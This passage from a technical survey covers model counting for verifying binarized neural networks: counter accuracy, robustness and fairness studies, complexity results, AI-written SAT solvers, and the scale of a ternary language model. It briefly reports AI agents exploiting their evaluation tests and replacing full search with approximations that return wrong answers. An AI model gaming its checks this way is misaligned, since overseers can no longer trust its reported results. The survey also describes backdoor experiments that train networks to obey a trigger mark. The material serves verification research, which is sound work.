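The probability refers to the counter's own random choices. Most of the studies below use ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. With these values, if the true count is 1,000, the estimate falls between 556 and 1,800 at least 80% of the time.

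This is precise enough to tell a thousand harmful inputs from a million, but not to compare networks with similar counts. The permitted error is a factor of 1.8 in either direction, so two networks with equal counts could receive estimates that differ by a factor of 3.24. The work grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving ε makes it about four times as large, while lowering δ only adds repetitions.

### Counting inputs instead of assignments

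Leaving out some of a gate's clauses can add satisfying assignments, so a formula may have more satisfying assignments than there are harmful inputs. Baluta and colleagues give the example of a comparator whose outputs, y1 and y2, are the OR and the AND of the bits x1 and x3. Requiring y2 to be 1 forces both bits to be 1, but without the omitted clauses y1 can still be 0 or 1, so one input produces two satisfying assignments.

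Projected counting solves this problem. The user names a set of variables, and the program counts the settings of those variables that extend to at least one full solution. Projecting onto x1 and x3 gives the correct count of 1.

Projection works only if every solution of the original condition extends to a solution of the encoding, and every solution of the encoding satisfies the original condition when the extra variables are ignored. Baluta and colleagues proved that if two encodings meet these requirements and share only original variables, joining them with AND produces an encoding that also meets them. They could therefore prove that the requirements hold for one neuron and extend the result to a whole network.

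Projection also keeps the XOR constraints short, because they only need to include the input bits. In the study, there were at most 100 input bits, while the formulas had up to 3.5 million variables.

Projecting onto only some of the input bits instead counts the settings of those bits that have at least one harmful completion. In the four-bit example, projecting onto x1 and x2 gives 2, for the settings 10 and 11. Neither setting is a trigger pattern, because each also has harmless completions.

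### Exact counters

An exact counter searches like a SAT solver but adds up the solutions instead of stopping at the first. If the remaining formula splits into parts that share no variables, the counter finds the number of solutions for each part separately and multiplies them. For example, parts with 1,000 and 500 solutions give 500,000 solutions in total, without the counter visiting each combination. It also stores the count for each part so it can reuse it if the same part comes up again.

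This works best when the variables are loosely connected. In a fully connected BNN, however, every neuron depends on every neuron in the previous layer, so the formula seldom splits early in the search. Shaw and Meel (2024), in *Model Counting in the Wild*, compared counters on 2,262 formulas from 11 applications, with one hour per formula. Of these, 417 came from BNNs:

| Counter | Type | BNN formulas counted |
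|---|---|---|
| ApproxMC | approximate | 317 |
| GPMC | exact | 249 |
| D4 | exact | 165 |
| Ganak | exact with high probability | 0 |

GPMC was faster than ApproxMC on roughly 200 of these formulas, so it makes sense to try an exact counter first or run both. Together, the four programs counted the solutions of 329 formulas.

Newer tools still combine exact and approximate counters. *CSB* (2026) presents a program that counts the solutions of formulas about fixed-length whole numbers, called bit-vector formulas, using Ganak for exact counts and ApproxMC for estimates. Of 661 formulas, it counted the solutions of 418 exactly and 640 approximately, while an earlier approximate counter managed 111. The program may help with networks whose numbers have several bits, although these results are for bit-vector formulas in general.

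### Counting from a list of trigger patterns

Counting is much easier if one already has a list of trigger patterns. A simple sampling method corrects for the overlaps between them:

1. Choose a pattern at random, with probability proportional to the number of inputs it covers.
2. Choose a random input that it covers.
3. Score 1 if no earlier pattern in the list covers that input, and 0 otherwise.

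The average score multiplied by the sum of the pattern sizes estimates the number of distinct inputs. The three minimal patterns in the four-bit example cover two inputs each, so the sum is 6. The first two patterns already cover both inputs of the third, so the average score is 4/6 and the estimate is 4/6 × 6 = 4.

The method works even if harmful inputs are extremely rare, because it samples only inputs that some pattern covers. With k patterns, the average score is at least 1/k. *Scalable Algorithms for Approximate DNF Model Counting* (2026) improves on this family of methods by using a rule to determine during the run when to stop sampling. If the list of patterns is incomplete, the result estimates only how many inputs the listed patterns cover.

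### The first large study of binarized networks

Baluta and colleagues built NPAQ, a tool that translates a BNN and a property into clauses and passes them to ApproxMC. It was the first tool to give such estimates for neural networks with a guaranteed error bound. They tested 84 BNNs with one to three hidden layers and 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. Some classified MNIST digits, reduced to black-and-white images of 10 × 10 pixels. Others predicted from the Adult records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

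These networks and their properties gave 1,056 formulas. Translation took at most about a minute per network, and NPAQ counted the solutions to 97.1% of the formulas within the limit of 24 hours per formula. Of the 31 formulas that timed out, 27 involved the largest network design. Formulas with many solutions did not take noticeably longer than those with few.

To measure robustness, the researchers estimated how many ways of flipping a given number of pixels in each of 30 test images would change the network's answer. The table gives the average share of altered images that changed the answer.

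| Neurons in hidden layers | Accuracy | Up to 2 pixels flipped | 5 pixels flipped | Timeouts for 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 22.3% | 0 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 27.9% | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 24.0% | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 38.7% | 17 |

Baluta and colleagues conclude that the most accurate network also has the most adversarial inputs. Their table supports this only for five pixels, where the figure comes from the 13 images for which counting finished. For up to two pixels, the network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons has more adversarial inputs than the most accurate one.

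Retraining the networks on adversarial images should make them more robust, but in 11 of 16 comparisons, the retrained network had more adversarial inputs than the original. The largest gap in those comparisons was less than a factor of two, and the guarantee allows estimates of two equal counts to differ by up to a factor of 3.24. Averaging over 30 images probably reduces the error, but the guarantee alone does not establish which networks are more robust.

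These questions also didn't require a model counter. A 100-pixel image has only 5,051 versions with at most two flipped pixels, and about 75 million with exactly five. Networks this small can realistically process a million images per second, so trying all 75 million would take about 75 seconds and give an exact count.

The fairness queries, with 66 input bits, are a better use of the method because their domain is too large to enumerate. Some bit patterns do not stand for any category (for example, three bits encode five values for race), and the researchers excluded these from the domain. They then estimated how often changing only gender, race or marital status would change the predicted income. On average, the prediction changed for 19% of the possible inputs. The results for changing gender from female to male were:

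| Neurons in hidden layers | Same prediction | Higher income | Lower income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89.17% | 9.13% | 2.07% | 100.37% |
| 50, 20 | 74.94% | 18.69% | 6.58% | 100.21% |
| 100, 50 | 80.04% | 9.34% | 12.11% | 101.49% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 83.86% | 5.84% | 10.19% | 99.89% |

Two networks favour men and two favour women, although all four learned the same task from the same data. Most of the 66-bit patterns describe combinations of features that few or no real people have. The training data do little to determine how a network treats such combinations, which may explain why the networks differ.

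### How accurate the estimates are in practice

The three outcomes in the fairness table cover every case, so their exact shares would add up to 100%. NPAQ estimated each share separately, and the sums for the 12 combinations of network and attribute range from 98.4% to 103.1%. This suggests errors of a few percent, far below the permitted 80%, although it mainly tests the largest of the three shares.

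Baluta and colleagues also lowered the tolerance ε from 0.8 to 0.1 for three fairness queries. The estimates changed by less than 10%, while the average running time rose about sixteenfold. With ε at 0.1, lowering δ from 0.2 to 0.01 increased the time for the gender query from 3.2 to 15.5 hours but barely changed the estimate.

Zhang and colleagues found much larger errors when they compared NPAQ's estimates with exact counts from their decision-diagram tool, BDD4BNN. Of 115 estimates, 89 (77%) were within the permitted range, slightly below the guaranteed 80%. Chance could explain a gap that small, but nearly all the estimates should have been in range if errors are usually a few percent.

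BDD4BNN and NPAQ may have been counting different things. For one network, BDD4BNN reported that 26% of images with up to three flipped pixels were adversarial, but 97% of those with up to four. NPAQ estimated 31% and 32% for the same two cases. The jump in BDD4BNN's exact figures is hard to explain, so an error in one of the translations seems as likely as an error in the counting.

BDD4BNN was also 5 to 1,340 times faster than NPAQ on these queries, which have small domains. But NPAQ produced estimates for domains of up to 2^96 inputs, far larger than BDD4BNN can compile in full.

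### Native counting and certificates

Yang and colleagues extended ApproxMC in the same way as they had extended the SAT solver, so that it takes each neuron as a single constraint. They tested the result on the 960 robustness formulas from the NPAQ study, with ε = 0.8, δ = 0.2 and a limit of 5,000 seconds each:

| Counter | How it represents a neuron | Formulas counted |
|---|---|---|
| Ganak (exact) | clauses | 424 |
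| ApproxMC | clauses | 770 |
| ApproxMC-PB | inequalities | 816 |
| ApproxMC-BNN | one native constraint | 868 |

Ganak did far better here than in the test by Shaw and Meel, where it counted none of the BNN formulas, but the two tests used different formulas and time limits, so the results are not directly comparable. PBCount, an exact counter that works with inequalities, failed on all 960 formulas.

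An approximate counter can also produce a certificate that records how many XOR constraints it used and which solutions it found in each repetition. A checker confirms that each recorded solution is valid, then uses the certified UNSAT proofs described earlier to confirm that there are no others under those constraints. The certificate shows that the program carried out the procedure correctly, assuming that its random choices were truly random, but a correct run can still produce an estimate outside the tolerance by chance. The researchers verified the mathematical proof of the overall guarantee by computer.

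Native constraints made a much larger difference to certified counting:

| Neurons represented as | Counted with a certificate | Certificate checked |
|---|---|---|
| clauses | 663 | 41 |
| native constraints | 832 | 827 |

When the constraints are encoded as clauses, the certificate must list the value of every auxiliary variable in every solution, which makes it enormous. Native constraints need no auxiliary variables. On the formulas that both versions certified, the native version was 218 times faster.

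The result makes certified counting practical for BNNs of this size. But the test used the robustness formulas, whose domains contain at most about 75 million inputs, so it does not show how well certified counting works on domains too large to enumerate.

### A share of bit patterns is not a frequency

The number of harmful inputs divided by the size of the domain is the probability of a harmful input only if inputs are uniformly random. Almost every random setting of 100 black-and-white pixels looks like noise, so this fraction mostly describes the network's behaviour on images that nobody would send.

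The backdoor experiments by Baluta and colleagues show how much this matters. They trained 20 networks to assign a target class to any image with a certain mark, and saved each at three stages of training. NPAQ estimated how often the attack worked across all images with the mark, and the researchers measured how often it worked on marked test images. Three of the results were:

| Neurons in hidden layers | Target class | Training stage | All images with the mark | Test images with the mark |
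|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 30 | 0.19% | 77.70% |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 70.31% | 74.20% |
| 200, 100, 100 | 5 | 30 | 25.39% | 11.96% |

Approximation cannot explain the difference in the first row, since a factor of 1.8 would raise 0.19% only to 0.34%. During training, this network's success rate on test images rose from 54% to 62% and then 78%, while its share of all marked images rose from 2.3% to 12% and then fell to 0.19%. For half of the 20 networks, the attack was strongest at different stages under the two measures.

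Baluta and colleagues take this as evidence that a test set is a poor guide to an attack's success on other images. They are correct, but the 77.70% is the right figure for how often the mark works on handwritten digits. Someone relying on the uniform share would conclude that this attack had almost completely failed.

In the four-bit example, the network always has 4 harmful inputs, but how often they occur depends on the probabilities of the input bits. Half of the inputs with x1 = 1 are harmful and none of the others are, so the harmful share is 25% if every bit is fair. If x1 = 1 occurs with probability 0.01 and the other bits are fair, the share is 0.01 · 0.5, or 0.5%. With probability 0.99, it is 49.5%.

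### Weighted counting

Weighted counting gives each input bit its own probability of being 1. The weight of an input is the product of the probabilities of its bit values, and the program adds up the weights of all harmful inputs. If every bit has probability 1/2, the total is the fraction of all possible inputs that are harmful.

A decision diagram or d-DNNF circuit makes it easy to calculate how often harmful inputs occur under a different input distribution, because one only has to replace the factors of 1/2 with the chosen probabilities. After compiling the formula once, trying many distributions takes little computation. However, the numbers can become too small for ordinary double precision, which rounds the product of 1,100 factors of 1/2 to zero. *Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (2025) reports such errors in experiments and recommends number formats with a larger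 range.

For formulas too large to compile, *Taming Discrete Integration via the Boon of Dimensionality* (Dudek, Fried and Meel, 2020) shows how to add bits so that the number of solutions reflects each biased bit's probability. Suppose x should be 1 with probability 2/3. The paper's tool, DeWeight, adds a new bit a and the clause (x OR a). This gives two solutions with x = 1, because a can be 0 or 1, and one with x = 0, because a must be 1. Two thirds of the solutions therefore have x = 1, and an ordinary counter can count the solutions of the new formula.

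For a general probability p/q, the tool adds enough bits to allow p solutions when x = 1 and q - p when x = 0. A probability of 1/100 takes seven extra bits. In the four-bit example, giving x1 this probability produces 8 · 1 + 8 · 99 = 800 solutions over the whole domain. The four harmful inputs have one solution each, so their probability is 4/800, the 0.5% calculated above.

An earlier method could represent only fractions whose denominator is a power of two, so it had to round the others. Rounding a bit's probability of being 1 from 2/3 to 3/4 lowers its probability of being 0 from 1/3 to 1/4, a factor of 4/3. Over 66 bits, such errors can multiply to a factor of more than 100 million.

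Dudek and colleagues tested DeWeight on the NPAQ formulas, leaving out 126 that had no solutions. With probability 2/3 for every input bit, it counted the solutions of 622 of the remaining 930 formulas within eight hours each. With a random probability for each bit, in steps of 0.1, it did so for 394. Ganak completed none in either setting. These test probabilities did not describe real images or people, so the results demonstrate the method without measuring how often harmful inputs occur in use.

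DeWeight works well only with about 100 input bits or fewer and with probabilities of a few decimal places, because each extra bit makes the counting harder. A more basic problem is that separate probabilities treat the bits as independent. In each row of the following table, every bit of the four-bit example is 1 exactly half the time:

| Relation between the bits | Inputs that can occur | Harmful share |
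|---|---|---|
| all independent | all 16 | 25% |
| x3 = x1, x4 = NOT x1 | 0001, 0101, 1010, 1110 | 0% |
| x3 = x1, x4 = x1 | 0000, 0100, 1011, 1111 | 50% |

Weighted counting with a separate probability for each bit gives 25% in all three rows. Neighbouring pixels depend on one another in similar ways, as do the features of a person.

### Putting the input distribution into the circuit

To include such dependencies, one can add a generator, a circuit G that turns fair random bits r into an input x. The query becomes

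x = G(r) AND network(x, y) AND behaviour(x, y)

The counter projects onto r instead of x and divides the result by the number of possible settings of r. Each input then counts once for every setting that produces it. For the last row of the table, the generator needs two random bits, with x1 = x3 = x4 = r1 and x2 = r2. Two of the four settings of r1 and r2 produce a harmful input, which gives the correct 50%.

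A Bayesian network can also describe the dependencies. It gives the probability of each variable's values for every combination of values of a few other variables, such as the probability that a person is married given their age group. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (Zhang, Ge and Ma, 2020) describes how to turn questions about such networks into weighted counting problems. Joining the resulting formula to the neural network's formula would give the probability of the forbidden behaviour under the Bayesian network.

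Both approaches require a model of the inputs, either written by hand or learned, that is translated into Boolean form. For a table of personal records, a small Bayesian network may be enough. A realistic generator of photographs would itself be a large neural network, possibly much larger than the one under test, and the solver would have to handle both networks. The number of random bits also matters, because the XOR constraints apply to them instead of to the input bits.

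Even an exact count can give the wrong frequency for actual use if the input model is wrong. If the generator never produces a certain input, the count omits it, even if it is harmful and users can send it. More generally, if the total probability the model assigns to the harmful inputs is too low by d, the estimated frequency is also too low by d. To support a claim that fewer than one input in a million is harmful, the model must therefore be accurate to within about one in a million on the harmful inputs. The (ε, δ) guarantee does not cover this error, because it applies only to the count for the model the user supplied.

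## Why some formulas defeat solvers

Solving times for Boolean networks vary enormously, and size explains little of the difference. Some image classifiers took milliseconds per query, while logic gate networks with about 450 gates, trained on the German Credit data, generally timed out after eight hours. Complexity theory gives good reason to expect that no solver will be fast on every network, but it does not identify which networks will be slow.

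### Building a formula into a network

One can turn any CNF formula into a BNN with a single hidden layer. Each clause becomes a neuron that outputs 1 if at least one part of the clause is true, and the output neuron outputs 1 if all the clause neurons do. With bits of 0 and 1, a clause neuron adds the plain variables, subtracts the negated ones, and compares the result with 1 minus the number of negated ones. The formula (a OR b) AND (NOT a OR NOT b) becomes

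h1 = [a + b ≥ 1]

h2 = [-a - b ≥ -1]

y = [h1 + h2 ≥ 2]

The output y is 1 on the inputs 01 and 10, which are the formula's two solutions.

A program that could quickly find an input with y = 1 in every such network, or prove that none exists, would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly. Checking a proposed input takes only one run of the network. These two facts make the search for a harmful input NP-complete, like SAT itself. This is true even for a single layer of clause neurons, if the forbidden behaviour is that all of them output 1.

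The construction also preserves the number of solutions, so counting harmful inputs is as hard as #SAT. The counting problem is therefore #P-hard, where #P is the class of counting problems whose solutions are each quick to check.

Counting can be hard even when finding a harmful input is trivial. Suppose the network instead outputs 1 when at least one clause fails. Making every part of any one clause false then gives a harmful input. But the exact number of harmful inputs is 2^n minus the number of solutions to the formula, so computing it is still as hard as #SAT. Estimating it is easy, because each clause gives a trigger pattern and the sampling method for lists of patterns applies. The estimate is little help in counting the formula's solutions, though. If there are only a few, even a tiny relative error in the number of harmful inputs amounts to more inputs than there are solutions.

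These worst-case results show that some networks are hard to search unless every NP problem is easy, but training doesn't copy an arbitrary formula into a network. It may produce networks that are much easier to search, and Jia and Rinard showed that designers can encourage this.

### The exponential time hypothesis

NP-completeness leaves open how slow the search must be. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which no clause has more than three parts. Under ETH, for some fixed ε above 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in about 2^(εn) steps. An algorithm from 1985 takes about 1.618^n steps, and later work lowered this to about 1.307^n, or 2^(0.386n). The exponent is smaller but still a fixed fraction of n.

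In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic independently disproved the hypothesis. OpenAI announced its proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, and Anthropic published *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* a day later. An internal Claude model found Anthropic's core algorithm without human input, and the proof also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

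Shiva Kintali soon wrote a simplified version of OpenAI's proof. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, quotes its main result. For every fixed ε above 0, there is a deterministic algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables and m clauses in at most

C_ε · (n + m + 1)^(c_ε) · 2^(εn)

bit operations. The constants C_ε and c_ε depend on ε but not on the formula. One can therefore make the exponential factor grow as slowly as one likes, but the other factors may become enormous.

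The original theorems are stronger, because a single algorithm covers every ε. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, summarize them, both algorithms take

2^(O(n · log log n / √(log n)))

steps, where O hides a constant factor. The exponent divided by n shrinks towards zero as n grows, though extremely slowly. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) points out that having a separate algorithm for each ε does not tell us how to combine them into one.

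*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's methods with a small example. If a formula's 100 variables could be split into two halves so that no clause contained variables from both, one could count the solutions for each half with 2^50 trials and multiply the results. Hard formulas do not split this way, so the method creates related problems that do.

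For example, the formula (x1 OR x2) AND (x2 OR x3) has five solutions. The method replaces each clause with a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause holds and 0 otherwise. In the second clause, it also replaces x2 with the mixture (1 - T)·x2 + T·x3. The product of the two polynomials, summed over all eight assignments, is 5 - 2T. At T = 1, the second clause depends only on x3, so the problem splits into two independent parts with three solutions and one solution, and the sum is 3 · 1 = 3. The slope there is -2, so extending the line back to T = 0 gives 5, the true count.

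For larger formulas, the sum is a polynomial of higher degree, and the algorithm needs its value and several of its rates of change at various values of T. No single value of T removes every link between the parts, so the algorithm must also try all combinations of certain summaries, such as how many variables in a part are true. OpenAI's fastest algorithm instead combines small tables of numbers along a network.

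### What is still open

Both algorithms count solutions, so the refutation also covers #SAT for every fixed clause length. P versus NP remains open, because the new algorithms are still far slower than polynomial time and nobody has shown whether a polynomial-time one exists.

The case of unrestricted clause length is also open. Brunner and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that, for any fixed ε above 0, no algorithm solves CNF formulas with n variables and clauses of any length in 2^((1-ε)n) steps times a polynomial in the number of clauses. Splitting long clauses into short ones doesn't refute it, because each split adds a variable and so increases n.

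Brunner and colleagues also propose replacing ETH with an older and weaker assumption, which Stearns and Hunt made in 1990. They prove it equivalent to the statement that, for every fixed ε above 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1-ε)) steps. An algorithm taking 2^(n^0.99) steps would refute this, but the new algorithms are slower than that for large n. Many earlier results showing that a problem is hard if ETH is true still hold under the older assumption, with a slightly smaller exponent. The counting version of the assumption implies that counting solutions stays hard when every clause has only two parts, although deciding whether such a formula has a solution takes polynomial time.

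### What the refutation changes for neural networks

Tseitin's method turns each two-input gate into clauses of at most three literals, so the new algorithms apply directly to the formulas for Boolean networks. If the formula includes all the clauses for each gate, the algorithms would also count harmful inputs exactly.

However, n in these bounds includes the auxiliary variables. The largest formulas from the counting tool NPAQ had about 3.5 million variables but only around 100 input bits, so trying every input takes about 2^100 runs of the network. Ignoring the other factors, an algorithm that takes 2^(εn) steps is faster only if ε is below about 0.00003 (100 / 3,500,000). The older 1.307^n bound comes to about 2^(1,350,000) steps for such a formula, so worst-case bounds for 3-SAT were already useless here before the refutation.

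A smaller encoding would help, but not enough. NPAQ's largest network had about 51,000 parameters. Sinz's binary counter adds at most two variables per input of each neuron, so encoding this network would take roughly 100,000 variables. The algorithm would then be faster than trying every input if ε were below about 0.001.

For formulas with a limited number of clauses per variable, OpenAI proved a slightly better exponent, a constant times n/√(log n). If that constant were 1, the exponent would be about 0.26n for 3.5 million variables and 0.29n for 100,000. But Dias and Lima traced the constant through the proof for random formulas with 4.26 clauses per variable and found that it is about 600,000, so the actual bounds are far higher than either figure.

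Other researchers have calculated how large a formula must be before the new algorithms help. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider found that OpenAI's algorithms try every assignment when the formula is below a certain size. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated the size at which Anthropic's proved bound becomes better than those of the best earlier algorithms, then improved the algorithm to lower that size.

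| Algorithm | Formulas | What happens | Size required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fastest | all | it stops trying every assignment (Szeider) | at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses |
| OpenAI's fastest | few clauses per variable | its proved time falls below 2^n (Dias and Lima) | more than 2^(1 billion) variables and clauses |
| Anthropic's, as published | one clause per variable, counting | its bound beats earlier algorithms (Majdoddin) | about 2^33,858 clauses |
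| Anthropic's, improved | one clause per variable, counting | the same | about 2^420 clauses |
| Anthropic's, improved | all 3-SAT formulas | the same | about 2^(8.6 billion) variables |

The observable universe contains roughly 2^266 atoms, so no computer could store even the smallest of these formulas. Better constants alone would not lower that minimum size enough for a computer to store the formula. Majdoddin proved that, in a simplified cost model, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can help with general 3-SAT formulas with fewer than about 2^6,000 variables.

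The new theorems do not give a result in terms of input bits, which would be much more relevant because a network has far fewer input bits than gates. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026), which builds on these theorems, leaves open whether stronger results hold for Boolean formulas in general. The refutation changes complexity theory, but it does not yet affect what anyone can verify about a neural network.

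### What makes a query hard in practice

Modern solvers handle many formulas with millions of variables and clauses (Green, Le Goues and Brown, *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*, 2026), but random formulas can be very hard to solve. Formulas from real problems usually have structure that lets the solver draw conclusions from a few choices. In neural networks, mid-range thresholds, dense layers, depth and arithmetic make such conclusions harder to reach.

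A single neuron shows the effect of thresholds. Suppose a solver sets the neuron's inputs one by one, and each is equally likely to match its weight or not. The table gives the average number of inputs the solver must set before the output is certain, and includes an XOR of the same bits for comparison.

| Unit with 100 inputs | Average number of inputs set |
|---|---|
| outputs 1 if at least 3 match | 6 |
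| outputs 1 if at least 50 match | 93 |
| outputs the XOR of all inputs | 100 |

With a threshold of 50, the solver gets almost no information until it has made nearly all its choices. It therefore detects a bad early choice late, and the clause it learns from the conflict may contain dozens of bits. Real solvers use better methods to choose variables than this, but they have the same problem.

Dense layers prevent the solver from dividing the problem. Treewidth measures how interconnected a formula's variables are. It is roughly the number of variables one has to consider together while breaking the formula into pieces. Dias and Lima recall that exact counting takes time exponential in the treewidth but only polynomial in the number of variables. A chain of clauses that each link two neighbouring variables has treewidth 1, so a model counter can count its solutions quickly even if the chain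 has a million variables.

A fully connected layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons has a treewidth of at least 100, because every input affects every neuron. The guaranteed running time for such a layer is no better than for trying all 2^100 inputs. Setting most weights to zero can lower the treewidth, but only if the remaining connections leave parts of the network loosely linked.

Deeper networks are harder to search because the forbidden behaviour constrains the input only through the layers in between. If an output neuron needs at least 50 of 100 hidden neurons to match its weights, a huge number of sets of hidden neurons would satisfy it. Each set requires a different combination of conditions on the previous layer, and those conditions may be impossible to meet together. The solver can rule out many sets at once by learning clauses, but the same difficulty recurs at every extra layer.

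The evidence for this argument about depth is not clear-cut. Most of NPAQ's timeouts involved its largest design, but that design was both the deepest and the widest. When Zhang and colleagues compiled BNNs into decision diagrams, width mattered more than depth.

Arithmetic is hard for clause-based solvers partly because adders contain many XOR gates. As the table shows, an XOR gives no information until all its inputs have values. Green and colleagues note that clause learning can need exponentially long proofs for contradictory sets of XOR constraints. Gauss-Jordan elimination finds the contradiction in polynomial time, but it works only for systems of linear equations. Adders also compute carries, which are not linear, so elimination can handle only part of an adder.

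Multiplication is harder still. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 with a given product, a solver has to factor that product. A circuit that multiplies two 1,024-bit numbers needs only about six million gates, far fewer than the 189 million in one of the TTnets for CIFAR-10, but RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring products of this size. Networks with weights of several bits don't usually pose this problem, because one of the two numbers in each multiplication is a fixed weight. The solver loses this advantage when both numbers depend on the input.

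### Solvers written by AI for one family of formulas

Since difficulty depends so much on structure, a solver designed for one type of formula can be much faster than a general one. People built one such solver, CryptoMiniSat-BNN, by hand. In September 2026, Green and colleagues showed that AI agents can write specialized solvers cheaply.

They used 189 families of formulas from a public collection that the SAT community has built up over more than 20 years. The formulas in each family share an origin, such as a program-verification tool or a mathematical puzzle. For each family, they gave a coding agent running GPT-5.6 Sol 80% of the formulas and asked it to write a solver from scratch. A separate server tested each version of the solver on all the formulas but showed the agent only the results for that 80%. The results for the other 20% showed whether the solver also worked on formulas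 the agent had not seen.

A solver's score on each formula was its running time, or twice the time limit if it failed or gave a wrong answer. For each family, the specialist was compared with the best of four general solvers that had won past competitions.

| Result | Without checking answers | With checking |
|---|---|---|
| Average speedup (geometric mean) | 12 times | 5 times |
| Families with a speedup of at least 100 times | 27% | 14% |

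The specialists matched or beat the best general solver on 64% of the families. On average, each specialist cost $37 and took an hour and a half to produce. A general solver assembled from more than 100 prototype specialists won the SAT track of the 2026 SAT Competition.

The largest gains are likely to come from changing the method rather than speeding up the code. Many specialized solvers recovered structure that the translation into clauses had hidden. One detected formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proved them unsatisfiable by showing that they required more rooks than the rows could hold. A solver that does not detect this structure may have to search a huge number of placements to reach the same conclusion.

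BNN queries seem well suited to this approach. Queries about one network share its weights and thresholds and differ only in the domain and the forbidden behaviour, so a specialised solver could be prepared for that network in advance. But if the solver still had to try combinations, and each extra free bit doubled the work, the average 12-fold speedup would allow fewer than four more free bits in the same time.

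Checking a solver's answers is essential if nobody has examined its code. Green and colleagues cite cases in which AI agents exploited the tests used to evaluate them or replaced a complete search with an approximation that returned wrong answers. A wrong UNSAT answer would hide harmful inputs. Green and colleagues therefore required their specialist solvers to produce certificates, and used formally verified programs to check the answers. This reduced the average speedup from 12 times to 5 times, but users do not have to trust the AI-written code.

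### Inverting hash functions

A cryptographic hash function is the standard example of a small circuit that defeats solvers. It turns data of any length into a short string of bits, and its designers try to make trial and error the fastest way to recover an input from an output. The search for such an input can be written as a query with the hash circuit in place of the network and a given output in place of the forbidden behaviour.

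A formula can be fairly small and still defeat a solver. A standard circuit for one block of SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has about 135,000 gates, making it far smaller than many formulas that solvers handle in seconds. But the function repeats 64 rounds of additions, XORs and other bit operations, so each output bit depends on every input bit, and changing one input bit flips about half the output bits in an apparently random way. The solver can therefore infer almost nothing about the output from a partial assignment, and the clauses it learns from one conflict rarely help with the next.

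Researchers measure progress by how many steps they can invert in shortened versions of a function. Some of the best SAT results are for MD4 and MD5, two older functions with 48 and 64 steps. In 2024, Oleg Zaikin reported inverting 43 steps of MD4 and 28 steps of MD5 with cube-and-conquer. This method splits the formula into many smaller ones by fixing selected variables, then gives each to a clause-learning solver. The MD4 result also relied on extra constraints that narrowed the search. Both functions have long been insecure for other purposes because attackers can find two inputs with the same output, but this does not let them recover an input from a given output.

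A network behaviour that depends on such a function could be too hard for a solver to find, even if the network were small enough to translate exactly into a formula.

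## How far the method is from language models

The largest BNN formulas that solvers have handled contain millions of clauses. A language model is much larger than these networks and computes with multi-bit numbers instead of single bits. It also produces text, and nobody has a short definition of harmful text. The language models most similar to BNNs are ternary models, whose weights are all -1, 0 or +1, so one of these is a fair basis for an estimate.

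### The formula for a ternary model

*BitNet b1.58 2B4T Technical Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an open language model with about two billion ternary weights. The coarse weights reduce its accuracy only slightly. It averaged 54.2 over a range of benchmarks, compared with 55.2 for the best of five ordinary models of similar size. However, its activations are eight-bit whole numbers, so it is not a BNN.

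The model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer has an attention step, in which a token draws on earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, lists the default settings: 30 layers, 2,560 numbers per token, 6,912 feed-forward units, and 20 attention heads that share five sets of keys and values. These give the number of ternary weights:

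| Part | Matrix sizes | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and attention output | 2 × 2,560 × 2,560 | 13.1 million |
| Keys and values | 2 × 2,560 × 640 | 3.3 million |
| Feed-forward step | 3 × 2,560 × 6,912 | 53.1 million |
| One layer | | 69.5 million |
| All 30 layers | | 2.08 billion |

A weight of +1 adds its input, a weight of -1 subtracts it, and a weight of 0 needs no gates. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026) found in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* that 42.19% of this model's weights are zero. The other 1.2 billion each require about one addition per token.

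The number of gates per addition depends on how the circuit arranges the sums. If it adds the eight-bit numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, and so on, an addition takes nine full adders on average. If it keeps a running total of about 20 bits, each addition takes 20 full adders. A full adder has five gates, so an addition takes roughly 50 to 100 gates, and each gate takes three or four clauses to encode.

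| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Additions per token | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Gates per addition | 50 | 100 |
| Gates per token | 60 billion | 120 billion |
| Clauses per gate | 3 | 4 |
| Clauses per token | 180 billion | 480 billion |
| Clauses for a 100-token prompt | 18 trillion | 48 trillion |

These figures are a rough estimate for a straightforward encoding, and a better encoding might be several times smaller. The largest BNN formula of Narodytska and colleagues had 12 million clauses. Encoding the language model for a single token would take 15,000 to 40,000 times as many, and for a 100-token prompt 1.5 to 4 million times as many. At a dozen bytes per clause, the formula for the prompt would take about 200 to 600 terabytes to store, even before solving began.

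Fixed text at the start of a prompt adds almost nothing to the formula. In this kind of model, a token's values depend only on that token and earlier ones, so one can compute the values in advance for every token before the first one the solver may choose. Solvers that accept sums directly would also need fewer constraints, about 680,000 per token. But those constraints would still contain about 10 billion terms, because each of the 1.2 billion additions involves an eight-bit number.

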